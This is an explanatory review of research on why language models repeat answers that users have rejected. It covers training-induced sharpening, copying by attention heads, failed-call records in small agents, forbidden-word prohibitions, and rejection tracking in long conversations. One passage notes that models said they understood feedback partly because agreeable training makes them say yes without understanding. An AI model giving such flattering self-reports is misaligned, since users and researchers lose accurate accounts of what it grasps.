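The starting probabilities still matter when the rejection has some effect. Suppose it halves the weight of the rejected answer relative to all the others. An answer that began at 0.7 falls to 0.54, while one that began at 0.93 falls only to 0.87.

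### How training narrows the choice

In reinforcement learning on maths, the model typically makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the correct ones. The model samples correct attempts that were already probable more often, so training reinforces them more often and makes them even more probable. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives that the more probable a correct attempt was at the start, the more likely training is to raise its probability, and the larger the increase.

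Researchers usually detect this *sharpening* with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. A sharpened model tends to do better with one attempt and worse with many. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Training can keep reducing the share of problems a model solves in many attempts after its single-attempt accuracy has almost stopped improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the same problems for twenty passes. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its average pass@1 (single-attempt accuracy) on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from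 75.2% to 70.6%.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When one attempt in eight succeeds, at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed. The model can already solve such a problem, so more training on it can't make it newly solvable, but it can keep concentrating probability on a few ways of solving it.

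All of this concerns correct attempts, but a rejected answer is normally wrong. *Differential Smoothing* predicts that the distribution of wrong attempts becomes flatter instead. Some measures of lost diversity also don't bear on whether a rejected answer remains the most likely one. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Three diversity scores fell on all six maths tests. But the scores cover correct solutions, which normally end in the same answer, so they mostly measure variety of method or wording.

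More direct evidence on wrong answers comes from Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They counted the distinct final answers that two models gave during GRPO training, treating mathematically equivalent answers as one, and did the same for an equal number of answers from the same models without training. Training reduced the number of distinct answers, even on questions the model had not yet solved.

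The narrowing on unsolved questions is surprising because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. If every attempt is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the question contributes nothing to training. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. The model also kept changing during training, which should have added variety if anything. Still, if each model's count covered only the questions that model failed to solve, the counts came from different sets of questions, which could explain part of the difference.

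These experiments sampled answers without showing the model its earlier mistakes, so they measure the model's starting distribution of answers, not how it changes after a user rejects one. They support the claim by Liu and colleagues that this kind of training can leave a model with fewer wrong answers to choose from. They don't test the other part of the explanation, in which Liu and colleagues assume, to simplify the calculation, that the model then draws from this distribution as if the user had said nothing.

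### What the history is worth

A model that used the transcript well could do much better. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of *policy*, or rule for choosing answers. A parallel policy draws each answer independently, using only the question. A sequential policy can also use the earlier answers and the feedback on them. Because a sequential policy can ignore that history, every parallel policy is a special case of a sequential one, so the best sequential policy must succeed at least as often as the best parallel one.

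A model can use the history by giving each rejected answer a probability of zero and rescaling the rest. Suppose again that the user wants *The Thirteenth Floor*, which has a probability of 0.1. The chance that independent draws include it is 19% for two draws and 27% for three. If the model excludes each rejected film, the chance is about 36% within two tries and 100% within three.

Exclusion can help a sharpened model even more. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.93, the right answer 0.05 and another wrong answer 0.02. Two independent draws include the right answer about 10% of the time. Excluding the first answer if it is wrong raises this to about 72%, because removing the most likely answer leaves the right one with most of the remaining probability. A model that seems stuck on a wrong answer may therefore give the right one after a single rejection, provided that the rejection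 removes the wrong answer.

The result holds for the best policy of each kind, but not necessarily for an actual model, which can use the history badly. If seeing its earlier answer makes a model more likely to repeat it, the model will do worse than one that samples independently each time.

### Confidence, familiarity and difficulty

If a strong preference for one answer causes repetition, confident models should be harder to correct. Jiang and colleagues tested this with two measures of confidence, which gave different results.

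One measure of confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the model's first answer. For Llama 4 Scout, a high score predicted that the first answer would be right, but the score predicted poorly how much feedback would help. Gains from feedback on the GPQA science questions were largest at moderate confidence, and gains on TriviaQA followed no clear pattern. The lack of a link between initial confidence and later success, mentioned earlier, was found using this measure.

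The other measure was *semantic entropy*. After giving feedback, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 replies at temperature 0.7, grouped them by final answer and calculated the entropy of the groups. They did this with Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout on five tasks. The models eventually solved almost none of the questions they had initially got wrong when the 50 replies mostly agreed, but 40% to 80% of them when the replies were more spread out.

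The two measures can disagree because, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out, a model may be confident about each token and still be uncertain about the meaning of its answer. For example, a reply might have 100 tokens, of which 99 are certain and only the film's title, the one choice that matters, is in doubt. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.995 if the title has a probability of 0.6, and only falls to 0.977 if the title has a probability of 0.1.

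A model can also repeat an answer when its measured confidence is low. For example, it might have ten equally likely ways to word its reply, all of which name *The Truman Show*. No single wording has a probability above 0.1, so a measure based on wording makes the model look unsure, even though it will name the same film every time. The same mismatch can occur under greedy decoding, where an answer needs to be only slightly more probable than its rivals. A score taken from the first answer also can't reflect how the later conversation changes the probabilities.

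The semantic entropy result is consistent with the idea that concentrated probability prevents correction, but it can't show where the concentration came from. Jiang and colleagues drew the 50 replies with the old answer and the feedback already in the prompt. The replies might agree because the model favoured the old answer from the start, or because it was copying that answer from the prompt. Researchers call the probability of an answer when nothing forbids it *semantic pressure*. Distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring this probability without the old answer and feedback in the prompt. The result is also partly circular, because a model that gives one wrong answer in nearly all of 50 samples is unlikely to give the right one on its next try.

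Jiang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a subject's popularity and Llama 3.3's accuracy, either before or after feedback. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things of varying fame, and measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a subject appeared in the training data, so the model's familiarity with a subject could still matter.

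Longer reasoning did not make models harder to correct either, at least in a comparison of five-digit and six-digit multiplication. Llama 4 Scout initially solved 10 of 450 five-digit problems (2.2%) and 4 of 450 six-digit problems (0.9%), but it improved more on the six-digit problems. Both tasks were very hard for this model, so the comparison provides little evidence about how easy problems differ from hard ones.

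Another possible explanation is that the models didn't understand the feedback, but there is some evidence that they did. When Jiang and colleagues asked, the models answered more than 95% of the time that they understood it, and slightly more often that they would update their beliefs. These percentages are weak evidence, because a model trained to be agreeable can easily say yes without understanding. Better evidence comes from an example in which Llama 4 Scout acknowledged that it had drawn the boundary of a region incorrectly and described the correct boundary, but then treated the region as a square again and gave the same wrong answer of 1/4.

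Jiang and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation of the mechanism. Of the causes they tested, only concentration on one final answer was consistently linked to resistance to feedback.

### When the model has no better candidate

A model may also repeat a rejected answer because it hasn't learned the right one. If its training data never mentioned *The Thirteenth Floor*, ruling out *The Truman Show* and *Dark City* will only lead to a third wrong film. A model that has learned the right film but still assigns a higher probability to the rejected one has a different problem, although the two conversations may look identical to the user.

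Multiple-choice questions make it possible to distinguish a model that fails to exclude rejected answers from one that has no other candidate, because the question lists every option. When Llama 4 Maverick failed four-option questions after ten tries, it was failing to exclude rejected answers, since it could have picked an untried option without knowing anything about the subject.

Open questions are harder to classify, but repeated sampling provides some evidence. Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times and grouped the questions by how often it was right. Among the questions it got right in no more than about 10% of samples, the model eventually solved 81% on GPQA, 75% on TriviaQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro when given feedback over up to ten tries. So the model could usually reach the right answer even when that answer was initially rare or absent. Unlike a bare "no",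 though, feedback that explains a mistake can point towards a new answer.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues drew 25 replies for each new try, discarded answers the model had already given and chose at random from the rest. This raised accuracy, which suggests that some failures came from not excluding old answers. Accuracy still fell short of the ceiling, partly, no doubt, because many of the new answers were wrong too. The procedure also reused an old answer when all 25 replies contained old answers. If the draws were independent, an old answer with a probability of 0.93 would appear in all 25 replies about 16% of the time.

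Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add candidates that a model didn't have before. *What Broke & Why* takes the fall in pass@64 as a sign that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues reply that a fall in the total can hide gains on individual problems. They found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult tests.

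The argument seems right about the total, but 256 failures don't prove that an answer was missing. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would fail to appear in 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Training may have created some of the new solutions and made others more common.

For someone trying to identify a film, a title that would turn up once in a thousand replies is effectively unavailable in a conversation of five turns. If the model has no better candidate, it should ask for another detail or admit that it can't identify the film rather than name *The Truman Show* again.

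## How the transcript both promotes and suppresses a rejected answer

Suppose a user asks which city is the official seat of the European Parliament, the model answers "Paris", and the user writes "No, that is wrong." (The answer is Strasbourg.) The rejection should make "Paris" less likely in the next reply. But language models also tend to reuse words that already appear in the text, so the earlier answer can make "Paris" more likely. Whether the model repeats itself depends on both effects and on how likely "Paris" was to begin with.

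In the earlier film example, the user's rejection lowered the probability of *The Truman Show* from 0.6 to 0.4, which divides the odds by 2.25, from 1.5 to about 0.67. A weak rejection could do this alone, or a stronger one could divide the odds by 4.5 while the model's tendency to copy the title from the transcript doubles them. The user would see the same replies either way, but the remedies differ. If the rejection is weak, the user might try a clearer one. If the rejection is strong but copying doubles the odds, keeping the title out of the transcript would lower its probability to 0.25.

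### How models copy from the transcript

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in a series of layers. The layers contain *attention heads*, which assign a weight to each earlier token and carry information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes *induction heads*, which are attention heads that copy from earlier text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's probability. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. It finds the match using a head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including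 pairs that never occurred together in training.

In a chat, this should matter most when a model begins its new reply the same way as the rejected one. If the rejected reply was "The film you are thinking of is *The Truman Show*" and the new one begins "The film you are thinking of is", an induction head will raise the probability of the same title.

Olsson and colleagues found that switching off induction heads made small models worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the switching-off test on somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Switching off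 the same number of other heads made little difference. But copying is almost the only way to predict artificial sequences, so it probably plays a smaller part in a conversation about films.

Some attention heads reduce copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" because that word is already in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. The paper attributes 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text to this mechanism.

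A copy-suppression head could help a model avoid a rejected answer, but it responds whenever the model is about to write a word that already appears in the text, whether or not the user rejected that word. It would make "Paris" less likely after "Yes, that is right" as well as after "No, that is wrong". If the user wrote "No, it's Strasbourg", the same head could make "Strasbourg" less likely when the model was about to accept the correction.

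A model also becomes more likely to write a sentence the more often that sentence has already appeared, according to Gumaan's summary of *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu et al., 2022). The study looked at text generation in which nobody objects to the repeats, so it doesn't show whether an objection would stop this increase.

### Separating the failed answer from the failure message

Gumaan measured copying and rejection separately, in small models that act as agents. When an agent's call to a piece of software fails, the usual practice is to add both the call and the error message to the transcript. Let C be the transcript before the attempt, a the failed call and o the error message. The *corrective gain* is

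G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o),

where P(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a after reading C. G is positive if recording the failure makes the same call less likely, and negative if it makes the call more likely. The logarithms are natural and their unit is the *nat*. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

To find out where a change comes from, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, such as "Call recorded." This message leaves the failed call in the transcript without saying whether it worked. The change then splits into two parts:

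copying term = log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)

meaning term = log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)

The middle quantity cancels when the terms are added, so their sum is −G.

Suppose a call has a probability of 0.01 before the attempt, 0.08 after the neutral message and 0.10 after the error message. The copying term is ln 8, or about 2.08, and the meaning term is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. G is about −2.30, and copying accounts for 90% of the change. If the error message had instead lowered the probability from 0.08 to 0.002, the meaning term would be about −3.69 and G would be about +1.61. Copying would still have raised the call's probability, but the error message would have more than cancelled the increase.

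Gumaan built a simulated office with twelve tools for managing files, contacts, calendars and so on. A program, rather than the models, wrote the failed calls by altering correct ones according to fixed rules, for example by changing the tool name "find_contact" to "find_contacts". Every model therefore faced the same mistakes, and Gumaan could compute the probability of each failed call without generating any replies.

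G was negative for all six models. The table shows the probability of repeating the failed call when the only candidates are that call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The last column shows how often greedy decoding would reproduce the failed call exactly.

| Model | Parameters | Before the failure | After the failure | Exact greedy repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
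| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

Before the failure, greedy decoding never produced the failed call. The averages of 0.54 and 19% differ so much because a model can write many things besides the four candidates. The three SmolLM2 models produced nearly all the exact repeats behind the 19% average, and two of the other models never repeated the call.

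### What the failed call's wording contributed

The failed call's log-probability rose by 17.38 nats on average, and the copying term accounted for 83% of the rise. The other 17% came from the error messages, which made the failed calls slightly more likely instead of less likely, as they should have. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message usually names the tool and the faulty argument again.

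A third version of the transcript reported that the same call had succeeded. Five of the six models were more likely to repeat the call after the failure message than after the success message, although for two of them the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A sensible agent wouldn't repeat a successful call either, because it would move on to the next step, so the comparison is an imperfect test of whether the models understood the error.

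Gumaan also ran three of the models on program repair. The failed action was a short Python program with one deliberate mistake, and the error message was whatever Python printed. Here the message did make the models somewhat less likely to repeat the program. For the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, it lowered the program's log-probability by 0.67 nats, which by itself would roughly halve the probability. But having the program in the transcript raised the log-probability by 71 nats. That figure is so large partly because it is a sum over the program's many tokens. Per token, the net rise was about one nat, as it was in the simulated office.

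The failed call became more likely mostly because that exact call was in the transcript, rather than because copying raises the probability of anything similar. The correct call, which often differs from the failed one by a single word, became 4.30 nats more likely, but the failed call gained about 13 nats more than the correct call did. In a further test on two of the models, the transcript recorded the failure of a different, similar call. The original call was then 13.71 nats less likely than when the transcript recorded its own failure.

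Rewording the error message, whether as a bare category name or as a long explanation with a hint, did not measurably change the probability of a repeat. Quoting the failed call inside the message raised it by 0.71 nats, and recording the same failure twice raised it by 3.33. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that detailed feedback helped models much more than "The answer is wrong!", but their models were far larger, and they measured accuracy. A hint can help a model find the right answer without making the rejected one less likely.

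The size of Gumaan's effect would not carry over to most chats. A rise of 17.38 nats multiplies a probability by about 35 million, which is possible only if the probability starts out tiny. The largest rises, of 30 to 52 nats, came from calls that tried to write to a protected system file, which the task gave the model little reason to do. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.7 can rise by at most ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. When the rejected answer was the model's first choice, copying matters more for how much it offsets the effect of the rejection than for the probability it adds.

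Models may also repeat their own mistakes more readily than planted ones, since they were already inclined to make their own. When Gumaan let the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 act freely on 24 tasks, 31% of its failed actions were exact copies of earlier failures in the same task. With planted failures, the same model's greedy repeat rate was 3%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a free-running agent can fail in the same way several times, and each failure makes the next more likely. Deleting failed calls from the transcript made this agent repeat itself even more, because its input was then the same text that had led to the mistake.

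The larger model in each family copied less, but larger models were no better at using the error messages. A line fitted to the six models puts the corrective gain at zero for a model of about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against trusting this figure, because leaving out one model at a time produces estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan, the sole author, ran the experiments on a laptop with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They show that a failure record can backfire in small agents, but not that it does so in a commercial chatbot.

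### Forbidding the most likely word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested how well an instruction not to use a word works when that word is the obvious answer. The test used 2,500 prompts that each called for one word, such as "The capital of France is ___". Rana ran each prompt with and without the instruction on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters.

Rana calculated each word's semantic pressure from the run without the prohibition, by adding up the probabilities that the answer begins with "Paris", "paris" or "PARIS", with or without a space in front:

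P₀ = Σ P(spelling) × P(the word ends there | spelling).

The second factor makes "Paris" count but not "Parisian". The sum covers separate possibilities, so it can't exceed one.

With the prohibition in place, Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and counted how many contained the forbidden word. A logistic curve fitted to all 40,000 answers gives the chance of a violation as σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The predicted chance rises from about 6% at P₀ = 0.1 to about 39% at P₀ = 0.9.

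| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Observed violations | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The prohibition worked more often than not. Even for a word the model would otherwise have been certain to give, the curve predicts a violation only 45% of the time. Semantic pressure also predicts the average result for a group of prompts much better than the result for any one of them, so two prompts with a pressure of 0.95 can produce quite different results.

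The prohibition's effect was close to all-or-nothing, which the averages don't show. Rana called a prompt a failure if the greedy answer contained the forbidden word. Among prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in the successes and by only 0.19 in the failures. Some difference is inevitable, because a word that greedy decoding chooses must still have a fairly high probability. But in a typical failure, the prohibition had little effect rather than almost succeeding.

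Prohibiting a word can make it more likely by naming it, an effect called *priming*. This happened in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In another 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining third, the probability stayed the same or fell slightly. Priming is a popular explanation for such failures, but it does not account for most of them. It was typical only of failures at low pressure, where the prohibition raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average, and these made up just 62 of the 624 failures.

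Rana then looked for where in the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, successes and failures diverge. A technique called the *logit lens* converts the model's internal state after each layer into the probabilities it would produce if that layer were the last. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 and rose only in the last six layers. For high-pressure prompts without the prohibition, it ended at 0.94 in the group that would fail once the prohibition was added and 0.93 in the group that would succeed. With the prohibition, it ended at 0.86 in the group that failed and 0.22 in the group that succeeded.

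The attention heads in the last layer lowered the forbidden word's score, while the *feed-forward network*, the other main part of a layer, raised it. In failures, the feed-forward network raised the score by more than in successes (12.4 points against 9.7), and the attention heads lowered it by less (0.8 against 1.2). Most of the difference came from the feed-forward network.

To test cause and effect, Rana took the model's internal state from a run without the prohibition and inserted it, one layer at a time, into a run with it. In the early layers this changed nothing. In the last layer it raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in successes, as expected if it erased the prohibition's effect. In failures it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests the prohibition had been promoting the word. The result for failures may overstate priming, because Rana drew prompts equally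 from the five ranges of pressure. High-pressure prompts make up 70% of all failures but only about a fifth of the failures in this test.

These figures come from the paper's revised version, for which Rana corrected several errors and reran every experiment. One correction concerns attention. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, which Rana had not checked for the first version. This pattern is therefore not a good explanation for the failures.

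Rana's task, which forbids a word in advance, is in one respect harder than an ordinary correction. "What is the capital of France?" has no good one-word answer except "Paris", whereas an answer that a user rejects is usually wrong and a better one usually exists. The task is easier in another respect, because the transcript contains no earlier reply for the model to copy.

### Ironic rebound

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models for something similar to *ironic rebound* in people. In this psychological effect, trying not to think of a white bear may make the thought come to mind more easily. Mann and colleagues used templates such as "Write about a trip to Paris. Do not mention the Eiffel," added up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and then measured the probability of the forbidden word.

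They report rebound in almost every model. The effect was generally strongest when the filler was about the same topic and weakest when it restated the surrounding text. But they measure rebound by comparing the word's probability with its average after the longest fillers. This shows that a forbidden word is more likely soon after the instruction than much later, which would probably also be true of a word that the prompt had merely mentioned. The comparison without the instruction doesn't name the word either, so the experiment has no equivalent of Gumaan's neutral message, which names the word without forbidding it. The results are therefore good evidence that naming a word keeps it available, but they do little to show that forbidding it makes the model more likely to use it.

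Mann and colleagues also switched off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time. About 27% of the heads raised the forbidden word's probability, 30% lowered it and the rest had little effect. Heads in the first eight of the 32 layers mostly lowered it, and the heads that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. They describe the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 as lowering the probability of words the model treats as forbidden. This goes beyond the finding of McDougall and colleagues that the head responds to any word the model is about to copy.

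### Agents that imitate their own replies

Copying doesn't require a prohibition or an error message. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied agents that play games, shop on websites and find their way through mazes. As the number of turns grew, the models attended more and more to their own earlier replies, while their attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. The pattern was also oddly precise. The tenth token of a new reply, for example, attended especially to tokens around the tenth position of earlier replies. Wan and colleagues call this *conversational inertia*. (The contextual inertia discussed earlier is a similar idea, but its authors compared the reasoning in replies, not attention.)

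In one experiment, the agent always started from the same place in a maze, but the transcript began with either four efficient moves (left, left, up, up) or four that went back and forth (right, left, right, left). After the back-and-forth opening, agents explored badly for the rest of the 60-step episode, even when the software showed the model only its last six turns. The opening moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the model had apparently made similar moves of its own and went on to copy those. These agents scored 3.1, compared with 32.8 when the software periodically cleared nearly all the history.

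Models also tended to do worse with a long history in other tasks. Across eight environments, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with only the last six turns. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, averaged 64.6 and 66.0, and did better with the full history in two of the eight environments. The replies were sampled at temperature 0.8, so greedy decoding can't explain the results. But the scores measure task completion rather than repetition, and a long history can also hurt in other ways, such as by burying the instructions. Wan and colleagues say they have not proved that the attention pattern causes the poor performance. Rana's result is a reason for caution, since attention to the forbidden word was as common in successes as in failures.

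### Where the studies disagree

The main disagreement is whether naming an unwanted answer usually makes it more likely. In Gumaan's simulated office, recording a failed call raised its probability in at least 90% of cases for every model. In Rana's experiment, forbidding a word raised its probability in only about 16% of prompts. Gumaan's failed calls started with tiny probabilities that had little room to fall, which may partly explain the difference. It can't fully explain it, because Rana also had 1,004 prompts where the word's starting probability (its "pressure") was below 0.2, and the figures imply that the word became more likely in at most 30% of them.

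The remaining difference could come from the size of the models or from the kind of text involved. A failed call appears in the transcript as the model's own earlier action, in the form the next action should take, whereas a forbidden word appears once, inside an instruction. Induction heads should respond much more strongly to the failed call, because the words leading up to it also match those leading up to the next call. If that is right, a rejected chat answer would fall between the two, because it is part of the model's own earlier reply but the next reply can begin differently.

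A model's size alone is a poor predictor of copying or rebound. Gumaan found less copying in the larger model of each family, but Mann and colleagues got very different results from two models with 20 billion parameters each. GPT-NeoX-20B showed the strongest average rebound of the nine models they tested, while GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. They suspect the difference comes from GPT-OSS-20B's training, which may have used more synthetic text.

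They also locate the problem in the middle layers, while Rana finds it in the last ones. The two results may be compatible, because a head in layer 14 can pass on information that doesn't affect the forbidden word's probability until ten layers later. Switching off heads shows where such information enters, and the logit lens shows where it begins to affect the answer. The studies also used different models, so neither result establishes which layers matter in a third.

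None of these papers tested what happens inside a large commercial model when a person rejects its answer in an ordinary chat. Gumaan's method could test this. A researcher could take a conversation in which the model has just named *The Truman Show* and compare the title's probability after "No, that's wrong", after "OK, noted", and after a rejection with the title removed from the transcript. The comparison would show how much the rejection lowers the title's probability and how much copying raises it. Gumaan estimates that this takes a few hundred passes through each model. If a model's developer doesn't reveal probabilities, repeated sampling would give a less precise estimate.

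## Keeping track of rejections in long conversations

Most of the experiments on copying and forbidden words placed the rejection close to the model's next answer. In a long conversation, the rejection may be twenty turns back, and the user may have changed her mind since. The model has to work out from the transcript which answers the user still rejects.

### What there is to keep track of

Suppose the user with the half-remembered film rejects *The Truman Show*, then *Dark City*, then *Pleasantville*. Before naming another film, the model only needs to check whether she has already rejected it. The order of the rejections doesn't matter. A longer list gives the model more text to search, but the check stays the same.

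The order of messages matters once the user can withdraw a rejection. Suppose she later writes that she may have imagined the car, so the film could be *Dark City* after all. The transcript now contains both a rejection of *Dark City* and a withdrawal, and only the later message counts. The model therefore has to find the latest statement about each film rather than just any statement about it.

A user can also reject an answer conditionally. She might say that if she saw the film at her parents' house, it can't be *Dark City*, because they only owned comedies. Ten turns later, she remembers watching it on their sofa. Neither message rejects *Dark City* by itself, so the model has to take the extra step of combining them.

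A rejection also applies only to the question the user was asking. If she later asks for the 1998 Alex Proyas film about a city where it is always night, the right answer is *Dark City*, even though she rejected it when she was looking for the film with the car. A complete record would therefore contain each answer, the question it was given for, the user's verdict and whether that verdict still stands.

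### Which kinds of tracking are hard

*State tracking* means working out the final state of a small world from a text that describes a series of changes to it. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use algebra to separate the easy cases from the hard ones. A light switch is an easy case, because the light ends up changed only if the number of flips is odd. A harder case is a row of five balls, with instructions to swap balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and so on. Counting the swaps doesn't show where ball 5 ends up, because each swap acts on the result of the one before.

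Transformers have trouble with the second kind because they have a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a long enough chain of dependent steps needs more layers than the model has. Transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that highly parallel circuits of constant depth can solve. The five-ball problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class that includes all of TC⁰. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-ball problem in a single pass for sequences of every length.

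Rejections in an ordinary chat are much easier to track than this. If the list of rejections is fixed, the model only has to search it, and if a rejection might have been withdrawn, the model only has to find the last relevant message. A user could create a hard case by keeping a numbered shortlist of five names for her cat, asking for dozens of swaps and then rejecting "number 5". Even then, the model could print the reordered list after every swap and read the name off the latest version. The theory therefore doesn't explain why a model would suggest *The Truman Show* again.

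A model may not learn to do everything it could do in principle. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers did worse than simple recurrent networks, which update a memory as they read each token, even on some problems easier than the five balls. But *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that transformers trained on swaps learn to follow them. One method the models learned resembles combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, so that eight swaps take three rounds instead of eight. The other first checks whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which excludes some of the possible orders. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns sequences of every length. However, the models were trained specifically for this task, so they may not resemble a chatbot trying to identify a film.

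### Searching the transcript instead of keeping a list

Kim and Schuster's test uses more ordinary language. The model reads what is in each of seven boxes, then reads a series of operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then has to list the contents. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) treats boxes that no operation has touched as trivial cases, because the model can copy the initial description.

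Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined models during this task with *probes*, small classifiers used to read information from a model's internal state. Just before CodeLlama-13B named the contents of a box, probes detected whether an object was in that box with an accuracy of nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Probes used to identify which of all the boxes held an object stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The model apparently kept no running record of every box, and gathered the relevant facts only when the question made clear which box it was about.

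If chatbots handle rejections the same way, they don't carry a list of rejected films from one reply to the next. They would have to find the rejections again for every reply, and could miss one any time they do. However, probes can overlook information that a model stores in an unexpected form, and the boxes task involves no conversation.

The same paper found that models handle an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" with a kind of tag that suppresses the word "jar" everywhere, not just for Box 2. Tang and colleagues call this tag fragile. They used it to predict new kinds of error, found these errors in the models' answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. A rejection that worked like this could make a model avoid *Dark City* when the user moved on to the Proyas question, even though the user had rejected it only for the earlier question.

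More recent models also have trouble when the question changes. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned standard test problems into conversations in which users add details, revise them or switch to a related task. Each conversation ends with the original problem, so the original answer key still applies. GPT 5.5 solved 99% of a set of school maths problems when it got each one in a single message, 97% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches of task.

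After each turn, Tack and colleagues also had GPT 5.1 describe what the user currently wanted. Its description was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. The same model solved 87% of the problems with two switches, so it sometimes reached the right answer without describing the request correctly. Still, the results suggest that replacing one value with another is easier for models than switching between questions, and that they are more likely to lose track of a rejection after a switch.

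### Early answers that outlast new information

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. They took 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summarising, and split each into short pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. She later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

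A small model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Fifteen models went through each conversation ten times, and their scores averaged 39% lower than when they got the original instruction all at once. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces together as a bulleted list, so splitting the instruction was not itself the problem. Most of the decline was in reliability. The best runs were only 16% worse than with the original instruction, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

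The models often answered before they had enough information, and those early answers seem to have affected later ones. In programming and maths, conversations where the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation averaged a score of 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. That comparison can't prove that answering early causes failure, since the problems that models answer early may also be harder to solve.

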